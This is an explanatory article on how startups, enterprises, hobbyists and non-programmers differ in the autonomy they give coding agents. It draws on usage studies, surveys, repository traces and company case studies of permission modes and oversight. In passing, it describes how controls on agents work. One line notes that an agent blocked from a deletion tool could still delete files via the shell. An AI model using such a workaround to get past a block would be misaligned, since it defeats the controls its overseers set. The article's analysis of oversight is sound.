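# How startups, enterprises, hobbyists and non-programmers differ in the autonomy they give coding agents

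## What autonomy means in a coding agent, and who the four groups are

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and continues through several steps toward a programming goal. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot CLI. Anthropic distinguishes agents from chat assistants, which only answer with text that the person must then apply to the code. Use of agents has spread fast. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey by the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which 31% of developers reported using AI agents, and a smaller follow-up in April 2026 in which 59% did.

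People who use coding agents differ in how much they let the agent do alone and how closely they check the result. Discussions of this difference usually compare startups, enterprises, hobbyists and non-programmers. Whether these groups behave differently depends a good deal on how one defines autonomy and who one includes in each group.

### One session, from prompt to commit

A Claude Code session starts when a person types a request inside a project folder. The agent then repeats a loop that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Asked to fix failing tests, the agent might run the test suite, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. Nobody writes out this sequence beforehand, because the agent uses each result to choose the next step. If asked, it finishes by committing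 the changes, which records them in the project's version history. On a team, the changes often go into a pull request, a proposal to merge them that colleagues can inspect first.

Much of what coding agents do is not writing code. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to log them. Shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system, made up more than 45% of the agents' steps, while edits to existing files made up 14%.

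The person can step in before, during or after the run. Beforehand, they can write standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start, set rules about which commands may run, or ask for a plan and approve it. During the run, they may see permission prompts, which ask for approval before the agent runs a command or changes a file. They can also press Escape to stop the agent, or type a correction that it reads after finishing the current step. Afterwards, they can read the changed lines, run the program, or rewind to an earlier state. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and found that people stepped in at all three stages. How closely they checked varied with trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action.

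Users interrupt agents more often at some steps than at others. In the SWE-chat sessions, 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted ended at the step where the agent presents a finished plan, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all steps. Baumann and colleagues interpret this as users redirecting the work before any code changes.

The stages also differ in what a person can still prevent. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a person can undo bad edits. Anthropic notes that these copies do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. Reviewing those actions afterwards may be too late, so the person's control over them comes from the prompt or from rules they set earlier.

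### Autonomy and review

Autonomy is how much an agent does and decides between one human intervention and the next. Review is a person reading or testing the agent's work before relying on it. Many discussions merge the two. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a working definition of autonomy as the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight, so any checking lowers it. Under the narrower definition used here, a three-hour unattended run is just as autonomous if somebody reads every line the next day. For example, Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents overnight and has finished pull requests waiting for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

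Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still pay little attention to the actions they let it take. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about both. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers did not intend the sample to be representative. The gap still matters because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code the developer reviews.

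### What the measures pick up

Suppose an engineer at a payments company wants to replace an aging software library. This example and its numbers are invented. She writes a page of instructions specifying the new library, the modules to leave alone and the tests that have to pass. She starts the agent in an isolated copy of the project with permission prompts switched off, and goes home. The agent takes 140 actions over two hours and stops. In the morning she reads every changed line, rewrites 40 lines by hand and commits 900 lines.

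The permission setting is the simplest thing to record about her session. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes several settings in Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent asks before most edits and commands. Accept edits mode allows file changes but still prompts for most commands, and plan mode holds off editing until the person approves a plan. In auto mode, an automated check, rather than the user, approves or blocks each action. The engineer chose bypass mode, which runs without permission prompts, so on this measure she grants the agent about as much autonomy as the tool allows. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

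A user's permission mode is a poor guide to how closely they watch the agent. According to the same Anthropic post, users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The 97% does not prove carelessness, since most prompts probably concern harmless commands, as Anthropic grants, but it does mean that manual mode may stop very little. A session in manual mode may also prompt rarely. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. Fewer prompts may also go with more reading, because Anthropic recommends "accept edits" mode to people who would rather review changes in their editor afterwards. Comparisons over time are unreliable too, because Anthropic changed the built-in starting mode from manual to auto during 2026.

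The number of actions per prompt is harder to game by changing a setting. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) draws on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which each prompt set off around 10 actions on average and sometimes over 100, so the engineer's 140 is unusually high. But the count doesn't distinguish twelve actions that a person approved one at a time from twelve that ran unattended, or reading a file from altering a live database.

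The length of a turn, from when the agent starts until it stops, has a similar weakness, since a faster model finishes sooner without having any less freedom. Most turns are also very short. The median was around 45 seconds in Anthropic's data from late 2025 and early 2026 and about 20 seconds for Claude Code in SWE-chat, while the longest one in a thousand lasted 45 minutes or more. A comparison of typical turns could easily miss any difference in how long the four groups leave an agent alone.

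Autonomy can also be measured by who made the decisions. For the expertise report, Anthropic had a model list the meaningful decisions in each session and attribute each one to the person or to the agent. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions cover which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. The engineer made nearly all of the planning decisions in advance, in her page of instructions, and almost none of the execution decisions. So she gave the agent less autonomy over planning than the average user does, even though her session is at the top of the scale by permission setting.

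Her combination would be unusual, because the two kinds of measure tend to rise and fall together. The agent took about 16 actions per turn when it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the person made more than 80% of the execution decisions. Decision shares also have limitations. They count choosing a database and choosing a file name as one decision each, and it is hard to say who decided when the agent drafts a plan and the person accepts it with a keystroke.

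Anthropic's older labels for whole conversations are automation, in which the AI performs the task, and augmentation, in which it collaborates with the person. Anthropic (2025) split automation into "directive" conversations, in which the person delegates the task completely and interacts very little, and "feedback loop" conversations, in which the AI does the task while the person validates the work, for example by sending back error messages. Augmentation includes iterating on a task together, learning, and having the AI check one's work. The engineer's session is directive, so it counts as automation.

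Anthropic classed 79% of Claude Code conversations in April 2025 as automation, but much of that work did not run unattended. Feedback loops, in which a person stayed involved, made up 35.8% of all conversations, or close to half of the automated ones. Anthropic warned at the time that agentic tools were blurring the boundary between automation and augmentation. The classification also covers only the conversation itself, so it misses any time an engineer spent reading the output afterwards.

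Baumann and colleagues divide the agent's surviving lines by all the lines in the commit, then sort sessions by this share. In 25% of sessions the human wrote all the committed code, in 34% both contributed, and in 41% the agent wrote at least 99%. The engineer's commit has 860 surviving agent lines out of 900, or about 96%, so the 40 rewritten lines put it in the mixed category.

SWE-chat calls the 41% "vibe coding", a term that usually means making software by prompting and judging it by running it, with little or no reading of the code. The paper's label depends only on who wrote the code, not on who read it. In the dataset's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back with corrections, rejections or failure reports after roughly 46% of prompts, and the rate was much the same whoever had written the code. Even in the human-only sessions, where the agent wrote no code, it was often explaining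 code, debugging or handling version control. The sample consists of early adopters working in public repositories, so it includes no closed company code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

The last measure, how often people check the agent's work, is probably the hardest to get right, though it sounds the most direct. Logs can count interruptions, and users in SWE-chat interrupted 4.5% of Claude Code turns. People can also loosen one kind of control while tightening another, as Anthropic found when experienced users let all actions through automatically more often than new users did and also interrupted more often. But the engineer never interrupted or answered a prompt, so her log has no record of checking. Reading a change in an editor or discussing it with a colleague leaves no trace in the agent's transcript. Anthropic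 acknowledges the same problem in its API data, where an agent that appears autonomous may have a human reviewer downstream.

Surveys can ask about reading directly, but they rely on self-reports. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment in which what code reviewers did differed from what they said they intended to do.

A second invented user is building a recipe website in manual mode. He approves 30 permission prompts without reading them, never opens the code, and is satisfied when the page loads. His permission setting and the number of approvals in his log make him look more careful than the engineer, but he reviews almost nothing. A study that had only the settings would rank the two in the wrong order if the aim were to measure whether a human had read the code.

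### Who belongs to which group

The four groups are defined by different criteria. Startups and enterprises are types of employer. Startups are young, small companies, and enterprises are large, established organizations. Hobbyists are defined by purpose, as people of any skill level who work on personal projects with no employer or customers. Non-programmers are defined by skill, as people with no formal programming training or professional coding experience.

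The four groups overlap. An engineer at a bank is an enterprise user at work and a hobbyist when she writes a game for her children in the evening. A founder who cannot program belongs to both the startup and non-programmer groups, and an accountant at a large firm who has an agent write a reconciliation script is both an enterprise user and a non-programmer. Figures for enterprises therefore include some non-programmers, and figures for hobbyists mix professional engineers with beginners.

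How much this matters depends on whether people carry their habits from one setting to another, and the evidence is mixed. Wu and colleagues found that reported autonomy varied much more between developers than between development activities, which suggests that it is a fairly stable personal habit. But developers surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable oversight for coding agents, did not want a single level of control, and the same programmer might want strict oversight for some files and light oversight for others. Both findings can be true, since people may differ in the autonomy they usually give an agent and still vary around that level. Neither finding compares one person's habits across settings as different as the engineer's bank project and her game.

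Researchers group and recruit people in different ways, so the populations they study differ somewhat. Salerno and colleagues had interviewees report their company's size in brackets, with 1–50 employees for a startup, 51–500 for a small or medium-sized company, and above 500 for a large enterprise. Under that rule, a 30-year-old family firm with 40 staff is a startup. Only one of the 18 interviewees fell in the startup bracket and 13 in the largest, and the survey of 115 people did not record company size, so the study can't be used to compare companies of different sizes. Wu and colleagues recruited part of their sample through the paid-survey platform Prolific. They limited that part to people whose jobs related to software development, which excluded most non-programmers.

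Company records show a user's subscription plan, which identifies the contract but is only a rough guide to the kind of user. A startup engineer may pay for an individual plan, and a bank may use Claude Code through a cloud provider such as Amazon. The plan can also affect how much autonomy users give the agent, because for part of 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and Team accounts but required Enterprise accounts to opt in.

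The largest datasets rely on a model's guess from the transcript. For its 2025 study, Anthropic had a model infer whether a conversation served a startup, an enterprise, a personal project or something else, and called the results educated guesses from incomplete data. In the 2026 expertise report, a model instead inferred the user's occupation from signs such as file names, vocabulary and the documents a user mentioned. It was told not to treat coding itself as evidence of a coding job, and it could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. Hobby projects with no trace of the owner's job would presumably usually fall into the other 30%. Occupation also doesn't establish skill, since a lawyer may have a computer science degree.

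Guessing a user's group from transcripts can also bias comparisons of autonomy. If a model treats detailed specifications, ticket numbers and strict test requirements as signs of enterprise work, the sessions it labels as enterprise will look more tightly controlled partly because it used tight control to identify them. Anthropic has not reported that this happened, but its published account of the 2025 method is not detailed enough to rule it out.

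## What usage data show about startups and enterprises

Much of the belief that startups let coding agents run more freely than enterprises do goes back to a study that Anthropic published in April 2025, which did not measure whether startups automate more of their coding. In the summary, Anthropic reported that people automated more on Claude Code than in ordinary chat, and that startups were the main early adopters of Claude Code while enterprises lagged behind. Readers can easily combine these two findings into the claim that startups automate more than enterprises do.

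### What the April 2025 study measured

Anthropic analyzed 500,000 coding-related conversations from April 6 to 13, 2025. It sampled equally from Claude Code and Claude.ai, its general chat product, dropped the chats unrelated to coding, and reweighted the rest so that each product counted for half. A model classified 79% of the Claude Code conversations as automation, compared with 49% of those on Claude.ai.

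The 30-point gap overstates how much more autonomy Claude Code users gave, because about half of it came from feedback loops (35.8% against 21.3%), in which the user stays involved. The rest came from directive conversations (43.8% against 27.5%).

Based on the model's guesses at project type, startup work made up 32.9% of Claude Code conversations. Anthropic published two different figures for enterprise work: 13% in the study's summary and 23.8% in the body, which describes the latter as slightly below the 25.9% enterprise share on Claude.ai. Anthropic does not explain the mismatch. If 13% is right, the enterprise share on Claude Code is about half that on Claude.ai, but if 23.8% is right, the shares are close and the evidence that enterprises "lag behind" is thin.

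The sample also left out much of the work that large companies do with Claude. The Claude.ai data covered only the Free and Pro plans, not Team or Enterprise, and Anthropic acknowledges that this probably undercounts enterprise use of Claude.ai. The Claude Code data covered only sessions that ran through Anthropic's own servers, which excludes companies that reach Claude through a cloud provider. The remaining enterprise conversations presumably come from people with individual accounts and companies that buy directly from Anthropic, and either group may differ from the typical large firm.

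The shares count conversations, not companies or people. A founder who starts 50 short conversations a day counts 50 times as much as a bank engineer who starts one long one. A startup share of 32.9% therefore doesn't measure what fraction of startups used the tool or how long they let it run.

Anthropic did not publish an automation rate for startups or for enterprises, and the published totals fit almost any ordering of the two. The overall rate for Claude Code would be 79% if startups had automated 70% of their conversations and everyone else 83%, but also if startups had automated 90% and everyone else about 74%. Anthropic did find that startup projects were over-represented on the more automated product.

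### How much the choice of product could explain

If one group is over-represented on a product, the data can show a difference between groups even if everybody behaves alike in the same situation. This is called a composition effect, and it arises because groups use different tools or do different tasks. The April 2025 figures allow a rough estimate of its size.

If every group automated 79% of its conversations on Claude Code and 49% on Claude.ai, a group's overall rate would depend only on how its conversations divide between the two. Since Anthropic weighted the products equally, the fraction of a group's conversations on Claude Code is its share of Claude Code divided by the sum of its shares of both products. For enterprises, using the figure in the body text, that is 23.8 / (23.8 + 25.9), or 48%. Their overall automation rate would be 0.48 × 79 + 0.52 × 49, or about 63%.

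The startup calculation depends on the startup share of Claude.ai conversations, which Anthropic doesn't report directly. It says only that the Claude Code share, 33%, is "nearly 20% higher". The Claude.ai share is therefore about 13% if Anthropic means percentage points, or about 27% if it means a relative difference. The first reading seems more likely, because a rise from 27% to 33% would be weak grounds for calling startups the main early adopters, but the wording is ambiguous.

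| Group and assumption | Share of Claude Code | Share of Claude.ai | Fraction of the group's conversations on Claude Code | Implied automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startups, "20%" as percentage points | 32.9% | about 13% | 72% | about 70% |
| Startups, "20%" as a relative difference | 32.9% | about 27% | 55% | about 65% |
| Enterprises, figure from the body | 23.8% | 25.9% | 48% | about 63% |
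| Enterprises, figure from the summary | 13% | 25.9% | 33% | about 59% |

On the likelier reading and the body figure, startups would appear to automate about seven points more than enterprises even with no difference in behavior. The other combinations give gaps of roughly two to eleven points. These figures show how large a gap product choice alone could produce, not what startups and enterprises actually did. A measured gap would have to be larger to suggest that the people themselves behave differently.

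The equal weighting is also an artificial choice by Anthropic. If people had held nine coding chats on Claude.ai for every session on Claude Code, the same method would give a rate of about 56% for startups and 52% for enterprises. The enterprise rate is even less certain because the data leave out Team and Enterprise chats, which would pull it down toward 49%, and Claude Code sessions run through cloud providers, which would pull it up toward 79%.

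### Whether company size still predicts the tool

The composition effect matters today only if startups and enterprises still choose different tools. The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (2026) reports on a survey of its newsletter's subscribers, who are mostly software engineers, with more than 900 responses. According to COR Summit's summary of the survey, *Claude Code Overtakes Copilot*, 75% of respondents at small startups used Claude Code and 42% used Cursor. At companies with more than 10,000 employees, Copilot was more common, at 56%. COR Summit attributes the difference to procurement, existing contracts and IT departments' preferences, though this may be its own interpretation.

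These figures are second-hand, and the survey drew on people who already read about the subject. The Pragmatic Engineer also made most questions optional and offered participants a detailed report on AI tools, which probably attracted the more interested readers. The startup percentages add up to more than 100, so respondents could name several tools, and someone at a large company who uses Copilot may also use Claude Code.

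A larger survey with less self-selection also found that Copilot was more widely used in large companies. JetBrains, which sells programming software and its own coding agents, surveyed more than 10,000 professional developers in January 2026, recruiting mostly through social media advertisements that did not mention AI. JetBrains' *Which AI Coding Tools Do Developers Actually Use at Work?* reports that 29% of developers used Copilot at work, rising to 40% in companies with more than 5,000 employees. Claude Code use was 18% overall, far below its level among the newsletter's startup readers, so the 75% should not be treated as a figure for startups in general.

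Copilot use is also an unreliable sign of low autonomy. GitHub sells autocomplete, chat and agents under that name, so a developer who reports using Copilot may never have started its agent or may hand it whole tasks every day. Neither survey's figure separates these two kinds of user.

In the next JetBrains wave, from May to July 2026, Claude Code's share of professional developers had risen to 39% and Copilot's had fallen to 21%. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) also puts Codex at 16%, up from 3% in January, and Cursor at 12%, down from 18%. It reports that 90% of professional developers used coding agents at work at least weekly. JetBrains did not break these figures down by company size, so they don't show whether large companies kept Copilot or account for a good part of the switch. If almost everyone now uses an agent, the 2025 contrast between startup developers using agents and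 enterprise developers using chat probably explains less than it did.

### How far the tool shapes delegation

The calculation above treats the product as determining the automation rate. Newer data suggest that the product does affect how much autonomy users give the AI, even for similar work. For a later edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic had a model rate conversations from spring 2026 on a scale of 1 to 5 for how much decision-making the user left to the AI. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and in Cowork, another Anthropic product for agentic tasks.

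About a third of that gap arose because people made different things in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork. The rest arose because people delegated more in Claude Code for the same kind of output. For example, requests for blog posts were similar in both settings, but the median blog post in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. For scripts and code snippets, the difference in the rating was 0.53 points.

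Model choice accounts for some of this but apparently not all. Anthropic's most capable model family, Opus, was used in 54% of Claude Code sessions and only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Among conversations that used the smaller Sonnet models, Claude Code sessions still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The comparison can't show that moving a given person from chat to Claude Code would make them delegate more, because people who already want to delegate may be more likely to pick Claude Code.

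JetBrains' figures by tool raise the same difficulty. The mid-2026 survey asked more than 15,000 developers what percentage of their work code from the previous month was fully generated by agents. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) reports an average of about 47%, with about 22% of developers putting the share above 80%. Among developers who mainly used Codex, 42% put it above 80%, compared with 32% for Claude Code and 28% for Cursor. All three are agents, so product type cannot easily explain the differences. JetBrains' explanation is that Claude Code has become mainstream and its users are no longer mostly advanced, while Codex may attract heavier users looking for better value.

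Geography made at least as much difference in that survey. In China, Japan and South Korea, 32% to 35% of developers were above the 80% line, about twice the share in Europe and the UK. A study that found more agent-written code at startups would therefore have to check whether the startups' locations might explain the difference. The JetBrains figures are also respondents' own estimates, and they measure how much code agents wrote rather than how much autonomy agents had, since a developer who approves every edit can still have 90% agent-written code.

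### Agent traces in public repositories

Public code provides a check that doesn't rely on a model to guess who the user is, because every repository has a named owner. In *Agentic Much?* (2026), Robbes, Matricon and colleagues examined 128,018 projects on GitHub, the main site for hosting open-source code. They kept recently active projects with at least ten stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits. In February 2026 they searched these projects for files that coding agents use, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads at the start of a session. They also looked for settings that told the version-control system to leave such files out.

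File traces appeared in 12.08% of all projects and in 17.21% of the repositories of 20 large organizations, a rate about 42% higher. Taken at face value, this contradicts the idea that established organizations lag.

Two organizations account for most of the difference. Microsoft, which has an unusual interest in using agents because it sells Copilot through GitHub, owns 938 of the repositories and had adopted agents in 25.8% of them. ioBroker, an open-source project, had adopted agents in all 48 of its repositories. The combined rate for the 20 organizations, recomputed from the published figures for each, is about 16.5%, slightly under the 17.21% that Robbes and colleagues report. Without Microsoft and ioBroker, it drops to about 11.8%, slightly below the rate for all projects.

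The remaining organizations vary widely, with Automattic at 35%, Grafana at 24%, Amazon at 13%, Google at 10% and HashiCorp at 2%. Because companies of broadly similar standing differ by a factor of ten or more, an average for "large organizations" is fairly uninformative. The list also includes the Apache foundation and the Rust and Kubernetes projects, which are not companies in the ordinary sense, because Robbes and colleagues started from the organizations with the most GitHub stars. The data don't identify startups. The 12.08% covers everything from students' projects to these large organizations, but excludes private company code.

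A configuration file shows that somebody set up an agent, but little about how much the agent then did. Robbes and colleagues measured this separately by counting commits that carried an agent's signature or belonged to a pull request made with one. Projects with more contributors were more likely to have agent files, from 9.71% in the tenth of projects with the fewest contributors to 17.88% in the tenth with the most. But among projects that had adopted agents, those with more contributors tended to have a smaller share of agent-assisted commits, and fewer of them passed 20%, which the researchers call pervasive use. They interpret this as larger projects using agents in more limited settings.

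Project size alone could produce the same pattern. On a project with 60 contributors, three people who use agents for everything leave a visible configuration file but account for only a small percentage of the commits. On a project with one contributor, the same habit makes nearly every commit agent-assisted. Developers can also switch the signatures off, and if companies require this more often than individuals choose it, the commit figures will understate agent use in company projects. The traces are consistent with large organizations adopting agents widely and using them for a smaller part of the work, but they can't show that any individual developer there gives an agent less freedom.

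### Business traffic through Anthropic's API

Data from Anthropic's API, which companies' own software uses to send requests to the model, look like the strongest evidence that enterprises are not cautious. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) classed 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai. Anthropic (2026) again classed about three quarters of API interactions in November 2025 as automation. Directive use made up 64% on the API and 32% on Claude.ai. Enterprises would be the heaviest delegators if API customers represented enterprises and Claude.ai users represented everyone else.

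API customers include many startups. Anthropic calls the API sample "enterprise data" because it mostly represents use by businesses, whatever their size, rather than by consumers. A three-person firm whose product sends customer questions to Claude falls into the same category as a bank.

The API traffic also includes work other than programming. Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them coding, made up 46% of API records in November 2025, and office and administrative tasks made up another 13%. Anthropic lists jobs such as writing sales emails, processing invoices and sorting messages into categories. A company that sends every invoice through Claude automates heavily by this measure, even if it has never let an agent work on its code.

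Some of the gap also comes from the form of the data. Each API record contains one request and one response, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, with no link to the requests before and after it. A Claude.ai conversation is recorded whole. A classifier has little chance of seeing a person iterate on the work in a single exchange. The interface also has an effect. Appel and colleagues attribute the high rate to the programmatic nature of API use. When a program sends the request, there is often nobody present to collaborate.

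Automation here is also a poor guide to autonomy, meaning how much the AI decides. Anthropic gives the example of a request to translate a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves the model almost nothing to decide. When Anthropic rated both kinds of traffic for autonomy, Claude.ai users gave the AI more on average than API users did, although fewer of their conversations counted as automation. The API tasks were also smaller. Anthropic's model estimated that a person working alone would need 1.7 hours for the average API task and 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task. Much business use of the API therefore seems to consist of narrow, well-specified jobs that run without supervision because they need little.

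The API's 77% and the 79% for Claude Code are weak evidence that businesses delegate about as much as the startup-heavy crowd of early 2025, because the two figures cover different tasks and Anthropic has changed the classifying model between reports. Changing the model can by itself move the result by more than the two-point difference. When Appel and colleagues classified the same Claude.ai conversations with an older model, the automation share was 45% instead of 49%. Usage also changes over short periods. The directive share on Claude.ai fell from 39% in August 2025 to 32% three months later. That seven-point drop is as large as the gap that product choice would create between startups and enterprises in the calculation above.

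### The closest thing to autonomy by company size

None of these datasets reports autonomy itself by company size. Anthropic rates autonomy but does not separate large companies from small ones. JetBrains asks how much code agents write but breaks the answers down by experience, tool, language and region. Salerno and colleagues interviewed too few startup employees for a comparison.

Augment Code's *State of AI Native Engineering 2026* (2026) comes closest to comparing startups with enterprises, because it breaks down two of its survey results by the size of the engineering team. Augment Code sells AI coding tools. Among teams of 201 to 1,000 engineers, 61% had agents running workflows with engineers overseeing them, compared with about a third of small teams. Yet the large teams reported the lowest share of AI-generated code, at 37%, while teams of 1 to 10 engineers and of 51 to 200 both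 reported more than 50%. Augment Code concludes that larger organizations deploy AI more deliberately, and that governance limits the volume of generated code while the process around it matures.

This resembles the GitHub pattern, in which bigger projects were more likely to have set up agents but had a smaller share of agent-assisted commits. The two sources have different weaknesses, so their agreement is some reason to take the pattern seriously, but it is weak support for a claim about autonomy. "Engineer oversight" could mean approving each command or glancing at a finished pull request, which give an agent very different amounts of freedom. The share of AI-generated code also doesn't fall steadily with team size, since teams of 51 to 200 engineers are in the top group and teams of 11 to 50 are not.

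The survey also looks small. On one question about how worried respondents were, 168 people gave an answer other than "neutral". If the whole sample is about that large, some size brackets may contain only a few dozen people, so a few unusual teams could account for part of the difference.

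## The view that organizational risk tolerance decides

Augment Code attributes the lower share of AI-generated code in large engineering teams to governance. This is one version of a common explanation for the difference between startups and enterprises. On this view, a company decides how much risk it will accept, and its engineers give coding agents as much autonomy as that allows. If so, an engineer who moved from a bank to a startup would soon let the agent run more freely, even with the same skills and tool.

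### Why an enterprise might hold its agents back

An enterprise has contracts with customers, auditors who ask who approved what, and in some industries regulators who can impose fines. A fault may affect millions of people, but a feature that arrives a month late seldom threatens the survival of a company that already has products to sell.

A startup may be in the opposite position. If it has eight months of cash and no paying customers, shipping late could end the company, while a fault would only annoy a few dozen trial users. Careful review takes time the startup can't replace.

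Personal blame can make an approver more cautious than the company would want. In an invented example, carefully reading an agent's change takes an hour and costs the company $100, while skipping the reading adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault costing $50,000. The expected loss from skipping it is $50, so the company would save money on average. But the approver doesn't receive the savings, and her name is on the approval if something breaks, so she has good reason to read the change anyway or make the agent ask before each step. A founder who approves the same change bears both costs herself, so she has no personal reason to be more careful than suits the company.

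Some evidence supports the personal part of this argument. Wu and colleagues cite a survey in which Choudhuri and colleagues asked 448 Microsoft developers how much AI autonomy they would accept. The developers accepted less when they were responsible for the outcome, and those with more tolerance for risk accepted more. The survey covered only Microsoft, so it can't show whether companies differ.

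### How company rules reach the agent

A company can restrict agents at several points, and some of the restrictions affect review more than autonomy.

Procurement and security review come before anyone installs the agent. According to Anthropic's case study of League, which builds software for health insurers and care providers, every new tool had to clear a high compliance bar and security reviews backed up by about three weeks, which kept the use of AI cautious. Drawing on consulting work at PwC Austria, Salapa (2026) writes in *Applying Anthropic Primitives at Large Enterprises* that teams in large firms must often ask a review board for permission before they write any code, and that much innovation moves out of sight as a result. Procurement can therefore delay agents or steer people toward tools the company doesn't control. It can also speed up adoption once a tool passes. Stripe worked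 with Anthropic on a signed version of Claude Code that it could deploy to 1,370 engineers with no setup on their part.

Administrator settings limit autonomy most directly. In Claude Code, an administrator can fix the starting permission mode for the whole organization, turn auto mode off, or add rules that block an action even when a user asks for it. Anthropic says it left auto mode optional on Enterprise plans to give administrators time to review it. At a company that uses these settings, an engineer's permission mode may be weak evidence of her own preferences.

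Restricting an agent's credentials and network access limits the damage it can do, even when nobody is watching it. An agent that can only read a database can't delete its records, however long it runs, and an agent without internet access can't upload the company's code to a public site.

Mandatory code review happens after the agent has stopped, so it doesn't necessarily reduce the agent's autonomy. It may do so indirectly if engineers ask for smaller changes because they know a colleague has to read every line.

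Sun Nuclear, which makes quality-assurance equipment for radiation therapy, has an operating procedure for Claude Code that holds whoever submits AI-assisted work accountable for it. The procedure requires at least as much scrutiny of AI output as of manual work, and an escalated review for larger or riskier changes. Engineers may not follow such written procedures closely.

Such controls are common but far from universal. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 53% restricted agents' access and 50% required extra human review for high-risk changes, while only 20% logged or audited what agents did. About a third of the sample identified as freelance or independent developers, so the figures don't describe enterprises alone.

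### WhatsApp and Zup

The most detailed account of blame inside a large company comes from *WhatsCode* (Mao, Kapus and colleagues, 2025), written by Meta employees who built an AI development system for WhatsApp. The paper covers 25 months of use from 2023 to 2025, during which engineers accepted more than 3,000 of the system's code changes. The system started by automating privacy checks and later became an agent that plans and carries out multi-step work.

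Mao and colleagues report that AI-written and human-written code had equivalent bug rates, but that people attributed human errors to circumstances and treated an AI error as a failure of the whole approach. This created pressure for stricter validation of AI-written code. The finding fits the blame argument well, since the caution would exceed what the risk called for. However, the paper gives no figures for the bug rates and does not measure how much stricter validation became, which weakens its support for the argument.

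Uncertainty about who was responsible made some reviewers more careful and others less. Some treated AI-written changes as harmless automated edits, approved them and assumed no liability, even when the summary of the change explained otherwise. Others assumed full liability for anything that went wrong later. The researchers recommend that reviewers explicitly take ownership of the AI code they approve.

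They support this advice by comparing two kinds of automated fix. A dedicated team accepted 83% of the fixes that replaced an unsafe library. Code owners across the company accepted 31% of a group of Android fixes, and often ignored them until the system abandoned the change and made a new one. Clear responsibility probably helped, but the fixes also differed in code and language, and the dedicated team had set itself the goal of removing every instance of the unsafe library.

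WhatsApp did not give agents the same freedom everywhere. Mao and colleagues describe four levels:

- autonomous operation for low-risk tasks
- supervised automation for medium-risk ones
- joint decisions for high-risk ones
- human-led work, with AI assistance, for important modifications

They don't say how many changes fell under each level. They report that, contrary to their expectations, starting in a compliance-related area led to better adoption than starting with low-risk work would have, because people there had the most tedious manual work. In that first phase, the share of privacy requirements with automated verification rose from 15% to 53%. Of the 290 changes behind that increase, humans accepted 108 without edits. A company can be strict about privacy and still use AI there first, as long as people review each change.

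Zup, a Brazilian software company, built its own coding agent, CodeGen. In approval mode, CodeGen reads files without asking but needs confirmation before every file edit and shell command. In autonomous mode, it works with minimal interruption. The company can also block particular commands or the whole shell. CodeGen records every action, partly to satisfy compliance requirements in regulated settings. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (Pinto, Camargo and colleagues, 2026) reports that these rules had to cover all the tools, because an agent blocked from using its file-deletion tool could still delete files from the shell.

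Zup let its developers choose the mode. Pinto and colleagues, who work at the company, observed that developers usually began in approval mode and switched to autonomous mode as their confidence grew. The company's risk tolerance set the limits, and within them the amount of autonomy depended on how well each developer knew the agent. The paper doesn't report how many developers switched or how long they took, so the strength of the pattern is unclear.

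### Regulated companies that allow long unattended runs

Anthropic has published several examples of companies with a lot to lose that let coding agents run alone. If enterprise caution generally limited agents' autonomy, such cases should be rare. But these are customer stories, for which a vendor chooses satisfied customers to promote a feature, and most appeared on the day Anthropic announced auto mode as the new default. They can show that wide autonomy is possible in such companies, but not how common it is.

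Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, used administrator settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 employees, including those outside engineering. The agent connects to core systems such as Salesforce and the company's data warehouse. Administrators could have used the same kind of setting to forbid auto mode.

According to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, hated approving prompts, but the company considered it too dangerous, for security and legal reasons, to let them skip permission checks altogether. One engineer, Kai Zhou, built a substitute in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He dropped it when auto mode arrived and now uses that mode for all the code he writes, but he goes back to approving each step when Claude Code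 reviews a colleague's pull request for him. Nuro's engineers also block the most dangerous commands outright.

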